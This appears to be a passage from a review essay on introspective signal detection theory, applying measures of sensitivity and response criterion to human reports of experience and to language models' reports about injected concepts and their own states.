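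Such shifts matter because researchers often sort trials into "seen" and "unseen" and compare the average brain response in each group. Suppose six trials produce responses of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If a person says "seen" from 3 upward, the unseen trials average 1.5 and the seen trials 4.5. If the person becomes more cautious and says "seen" only from 5 upward, the averages rise to 2.5 and 5.5, although the six responses are the same. The EEG data confirmed that a more conservative criterion increased the measures of both conscious and unconscious processing, so caution alone could make the brain appear to do more unconsciously than it does.

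Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures'*, disputed how much the experiments added. As their critics quote them, they argued that earlier work had already shown the main findings and that punishment can disrupt almost any psychological test. They also objected to an instruction to choose 0 only if "100% convinced" that there was no square, because participants might take this as a request to rate their confidence.

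In *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'*, Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues replied that the earlier work had not measured brain activity. They doubted that one sentence in the instructions had made a meaningful difference, since participants repeatedly saw the scale's proper labels. They conceded that their penalties were strong, but pointed to similar shifts in experiments that changed only how often a target appeared. Both sides accept that the criterion affects reports of experience but disagree about how much this undermines ordinary studies.

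The experiments fit Morales's view that people can change what they report without becoming more or less sensitive. But the d′ values measure how well people detected squares, not how well they introspected. The claim that penalties left experience unchanged also needs separate support. The reproduced lines provide some, and about two-thirds of the consciousness researchers in one survey thought that criterion changes caused by payoffs do not alter conscious perception.

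### Systematic errors and missing mechanisms

Michel distinguishes random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, from systematic errors, which repetition does not remove. iSDT covers random errors as noise, and its criterion covers one kind of systematic error, a steady tendency to say "yes" or "no". It is less clear how iSDT explains other systematic errors. If Schwitzgebel is right about the desk, people make the same mistake repeatedly because they glance at each part of the scene and find it sharp. This could be modeled in iSDT as an introspective response that is regularly too high, but eye movements would explain why it is too high.

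A stronger experience might not correct such an error either. Suppose someone can easily tell burning pains from stabbing pains but consistently mistakes each category for the other. They call 16 percent of burning pains and 84 percent of stabbing pains "burning", which gives a d′ of −2. If stronger pains were easier to tell apart, this person would be wrong more often. Mckilliam would first ask whether the person had misjudged the pain or only misused the word, since someone can judge a pain accurately and still give a misleading report.

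In *Models of introspection vs introspective devices*, Dołęga criticizes iSDT for leaving open what kind of mechanism carries out introspection. The model could count as direct, because the strength of the experience itself affects the judgment, or as indirect, because comparing a response with a criterion is usually thought to involve inference. Dołęga also finds it unclear whether introspection on this model only tells two experiences apart or also identifies what each one is like.

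Dołęga contrasts iSDT with a type of artificial neural network in which one part performs a task and another bets on whether the answer is right. The network's designers specify what information the betting part receives and how it learns, but several mechanisms could fit iSDT. Dołęga calls this "not an outright flaw" because nobody yet knows which account of introspection is correct.

Dołęga also notes that Morales does not explain how people should set the cut-offs for confidence. This is a more serious gap because iSDT uses those cut-offs to explain why people are less sure about weak pains than about strong ones. Unless the theory limits where the cut-offs can be, it can fit almost any level of confidence after the fact.

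### Studies of vividness in 2026

Barnett, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Vivid imagery is reported faster than weak imagery*, looked for signs that people judge mental images the way they detect things they see. People generally take longer to report that a target is absent than that it is present. Across five existing datasets, participants also took longer to rate the vividness of weak images than of vivid ones. Two of the datasets included detection tasks and imagery questionnaires. In one of these, participants' imagery scores and how much slower they were to report absence helped predict how much more slowly they rated weak images.

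Barnett and colleagues suggest that perception and imagery may share a mechanism that evaluates the strength of visual experience, which would support the comparison at the center of iSDT. But a simple criterion model does not predict the response times. If people answer more slowly near the criterion, they should rate both very vivid and very faint images quickly. Quick ratings are also not necessarily accurate.

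Morales's laboratory and colleagues addressed accuracy more directly. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Vividness*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine real objects, rate the vividness of each image, and reproduce or classify its sharpness, opacity and color saturation. Across two experiments with 200 participants each, people linked particular combinations of these properties to particular levels of vividness, but differed widely in which combinations they chose. Another 50 people did the task while looking at pictures whose properties the researchers had altered at random, and they reproduced those properties accurately. This shows that the method works when the researchers know the right answer.

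In a fourth experiment, 100 people imagined objects and later rated the vividness of real pictures. Some pictures had the properties participants had given their own mental images, and others had the group's average properties. Participants' ratings of the pictures based on their own choices correlated highly with their original vividness ratings, and their ratings of the pictures based on group averages correlated even more strongly.

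Huang and colleagues conclude that people can describe their mental images accurately and objectively. Their results are good evidence that people use the word "vivid" consistently and partly agree on what it means, but weaker evidence that the mental images had the properties people reported. Averaging may have removed random errors from individual descriptions, but people could also have described a shared idea of what a vivid image should look like rather than their own images. To test iSDT's central prediction, researchers would also need to check whether people describe vivid images more accurately than faint ones.

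## Language models' reports about their own states, 2025 and 2026

Researchers can ask people to describe a mental image, but they can't put an image with known properties into someone's mind and check the description against it. They can do something similar with a language model, because its internal activity consists of numbers they can read and change. They can then compare the model's reports with the changes they made. This gives them the record of signal and noise trials that studies of human experience lack, although the record is of internal activity, not experience.

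### Morales's studies of language models

Morales worked on two studies of language models in 2025, one of which, *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), concerns self-reports. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. They gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100 and trained the models on 50 choices per character that followed these weights, but never showed the models the weights.

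The researchers then estimated from new choices which weights the models actually used, and asked the models in separate conversations how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the training on choices, the models' reports barely correlated with these weights, so general knowledge about what people want in a condo doesn't explain the result. The researchers next trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters, which raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75. Reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled also became more accurate.

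iSDT concerns attention to conscious experience, whereas this paper sets consciousness aside. It uses "introspection" for accurate information about internal operations that a model gets from access to those operations. Plunkett and colleagues remain agnostic about whether the models introspect even in this sense. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching descriptions, without any process of inspecting their own preferences.

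The other study, *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025), tests an ability rather than a report. McCarty and Morales gave language models and 100 people tasks such as imagining a capital D, rotating it 90 degrees to the left and attaching a J to the bottom, which produces a shape like an umbrella. Raters scored how well each answer fitted the resulting shape, from 1 to 5. People averaged 2.85, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 3.65. People answered "I don't know" or something similar 54 times, and the models never did.

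These scores don't show whether anyone had a mental image. One participant whose questionnaire answers indicated no conscious imagery had the fifth-highest score among the 100 people. McCarty and Morales conclude that language-based processing may be enough for a task that psychologists thought required mental images. Neither study uses iSDT, so applying it to machines goes beyond what Morales claims in them.

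### Concept injection

Most of the experiments that resemble signal detection use concept injection, a method from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. To find a pattern that represents dust, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for similar prompts about other words.

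Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey multiplied the pattern by a chosen strength and added it to one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer, while nothing was added on control trials. A second model graded the answers. To succeed, the model being tested had to say that it detected a thought, do so before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and write coherently.

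At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injection trials and had no false alarms in 100 control trials. Its hit rate for detection alone may have been higher, because a success also required naming the injected concept correctly. The model usually did not report weak injections. A stronger signal helped only up to a point, because very strong injections made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text.

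Opus 4.1's answers also depended on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injection, the model said yes on 20 percent of trials without an injection and 42 percent of trials with one. Only 2 of the 50 answers after an injection suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

### Sensitivity and criterion in models

In SDT terms, injected trials are signal and clean trials are noise. A model that readily claims to detect injections has a liberal criterion, and its hits mean little without its false-alarm rate. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 27B before post-training, the training that turns such a model into an assistant. It claimed to detect an injection on about 40 percent of injected trials and 42 percent of clean ones, so its d′ was about zero. After post-training,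 it had some hits and no false alarms.

In tests of another model, this ability first appeared after post-training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training the model only to imitate good answers did not produce it.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed an earlier exchange. They removed each concept before asking about it, so the model had to rely on traces that the injection left in its stored activations. The researchers measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", with and without a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states.

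The table gives d′ and c for this experiment, calculated by treating the average probabilities as hit and false-alarm rates. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn during post-training to deny having thoughts, so they ran a test in which they removed the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests. The table includes this test too.

| Model and condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
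|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Qwen, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| Gemma, refusal intact (if 100 clean trials) | 10.8% | 0%, corrected to 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Gemma, refusal intact (if 1,000 clean trials) | 10.8% | 0%, corrected to 0.05% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gemma, refusal removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The document made Qwen better at telling injected trials from clean ones, as well as readier to say "yes". If d′ had been 2.15 all along, a criterion strict enough to keep false alarms at 0.2 percent would still have produced about 23 percent hits, assuming equal variance. The researchers also converted the activity in each layer into a prediction of the next word. After an injection, "yes" became likely in layers near the end of the network, but the last few layers weakened this signal. But the same document reduced a larger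 Llama model's average accuracy on injected and clean trials from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing.

The Gemma figures need a correction because the false-alarm rate before refusal was removed is zero, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction counts half a false alarm instead of none, which makes d′ depend on the number of clean trials. With 100 clean trials, removing refusal would have increased d′ from 1.34 to 1.81. With 1,000, it would have reduced d′ from 2.05 to 1.81. The criterion becomes much more liberal in both cases. Macar and colleagues conclude that refusal hides a capacity to detect injections, but the extra hits could come mostly from a greater readiness to report injections.

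### A push toward "yes"

A high d′ can also be misleading. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and measured how much each injection pushed the model toward "yes" over "no". After adjusting for the model's usual preference for "no", they found an apparent accuracy of 97.3 percent for strong injections in the first layer. They then made the same injections while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The push toward "yes" was almost identical, at 3.22 units against 3.19 for the question about injection. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the effects on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999.

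SDT does not remove this kind of bias. Calculating d′ assumes that the observer uses the same criterion on signal and noise trials, but here the injection itself pushes the answer toward "yes". This adds hits without adding false alarms, and the formula counts the difference as sensitivity. Lindsey had checked for this bias in Opus 4.1 by asking unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the objection is stronger for the small Llama model than for Claude.

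The results for Qwen are less clear. Injection hardly changed its answers to simple factual questions, but it moved the probability of "yes" by up to 26 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change for questions about injection was 39 points. Under several prompts, however, the probability changed more for the questions people often get wrong than for those about injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. It almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". A general push toward "yes" can't explain the correct choices, but an injected concept might make its own name more likely without the model detecting a change.

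Hahami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no answers by injecting a concept into one of ten sentences and asking Llama which one. It chose correctly up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, with up to 83 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the concept into later layers. As in the forced-choice tasks that Spener recommends for people, a general preference for "yes" doesn't help in these tasks.

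Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added the option "none" to a similar task with ten positions. Three small models located the injection on 44 to 66 percent of trials on average. The researchers had selected concepts that the models located well, so these rates would probably be lower for concepts chosen at random. On trials with no injection, the models wrongly named a position 11 to 37 percent of the time on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, this rate was 3 percent when the labels were letters in order and 87 percent when they were shuffled digits. The labels carry no information about whether an injection took place, so how readily a model reports one can depend on trivial features of the question.

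### Detecting an injection or detecting anything unusual

In these experiments, "someone injected a concept" and "something is unusual" are usually true on the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B had few false alarms on clean trials but frequently reported an injection after the unusual prompt. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen favored no intervention.

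These models may therefore detect irregularity in general, which would still be a form of sensitivity, but to a broader signal than the one in the question. Lindsey's original Claude models were not available for this test, so the result doesn't show that they make the same mistake.

Zou and colleagues think that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and does more than translate that change directly into words. Singh and colleagues use a stronger notion, which requires the model to represent its own states *as* its own. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeds a threshold. The program could be very accurate without representing its states as its own. The example also challenges any attempt to apply iSDT to machines, because SDT describes exactly this kind of comparison between a signal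 and a threshold. Dołęga's complaint that iSDT leaves the mechanism open matters more for machines than for people, because most researchers already assume that people can introspect.

Researchers can at least look for the mechanism in a language model. Macar and colleagues found many early features, or patterns of activity, that responded more strongly as the injection became stronger. Together these suppressed later features that favored the answer "no". When the researchers reset the later features to their values on trials without an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Zou and colleagues found that some components influence whether a model reports an injection and others influence where it says the injection occurred. This looks like evidence overcoming a default "no", but neither experiment shows that a model represents its own states in the stronger sense.

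### Reports at chance

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, applied measures from research on human perception and metacognition to eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. The experiments altered the models' activations, for example by scaling them or adding noise, and included sham trials with no alteration. One measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered trial receives a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial. Across 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' reports scored 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

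The test could detect success, since one model that Ferrara trained to report such alterations correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, even though it had not seen these alterations in training. Counting half a miss and half a false alarm gives a d′ of 5.15. A simple classifier that read the activations of two models without this training detected alterations with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models didn't use in their answers.

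Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models Ferrara tested, did much better in experiments where Hahami and Zou injected meaningful concepts and looked for the layers and strengths that worked best. Random disturbances may be harder to report. Opus 4.1 detected random patterns on only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength than it needed for concepts. Training and prompts also differ, so one failure or success is weak evidence about language models in general.

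A small Qwen model in Ferrara's study gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but was less confident when its activations had been altered. Its confidence separated altered from sham trials with an AUROC of 0.647. In signal detection theory, this can happen when every internal response falls on the same side of the criterion but the responses differ in strength. However, the result does not show that the model detected the alteration, because a disturbance that lowered its confidence in its answers to any question would have the same effect.

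### Claims to have experiences

A correct report of an injection is evidence about a model's access to its internal activity, not about experience. In some of Lindsey's examples, Opus 4.1 correctly identified the injected concept and also described an emotional reaction to it. Lindsey could confirm that the concept had been injected but could not check the reaction, and did not try to establish whether the model had subjective experience.

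iSDT can't fill this gap because it begins with an experience that produces an introspective response. If a language model has no experiences, every claim it makes to feel something is a false alarm, however consistent or detailed the claim is. There would be no trials with an experience from which to calculate a hit rate, so d′ would be undefined. If the model does have experiences, researchers still don't know on which trials they occur.

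*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found that suppressing internal features associated with deception and roleplay made models claim to have experiences much more often, while amplifying these features made the claims rare. The models' usual denials may be a kind of pretense, or the features may change how readily a model answers "yes" to questions of this kind. The paper acknowledges that its findings are not direct evidence of consciousness.

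Training could have the same effect. Suppose developers train a model to claim experiences 99 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. They have raised its false-alarm rate from 1 to 99 percent if it never has experiences, or its hit rate by the same amount if it always does. The reports would be identical in both cases, and neither result would show that the model had become better at telling whether it was having an experience. Training a model to deny experience raises the same problem in reverse.

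Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a less direct approach in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems* (2023). They suggested training models to answer many questions about themselves that researchers can already answer, while limiting incentives that bias self-reports. They hoped that the resulting ability would extend to questions about morally significant states. Plunkett and colleagues later showed that training can improve reports about preferences outside the training examples, which modestly supports the first step. They could check those reports against the models' choices, but extending the method to experience requires assuming that a model would report any experiences it had by the same process it uses to report preferences.

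Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* in 2026 that researchers should assume by default that AI is not conscious. In *Unconscious by default?*, Fleming (2026) objects to their distinction between intelligence and consciousness. He argues that they define intelligence so broadly that any capacity researchers can measure counts as intelligence, so no experiment could count as evidence of consciousness. Fleming would study functions that research on people has linked to consciousness, including metacognition. On that approach, tests of self-report could provide some relevant evidence, but a model that passed them might have the function without the experience.
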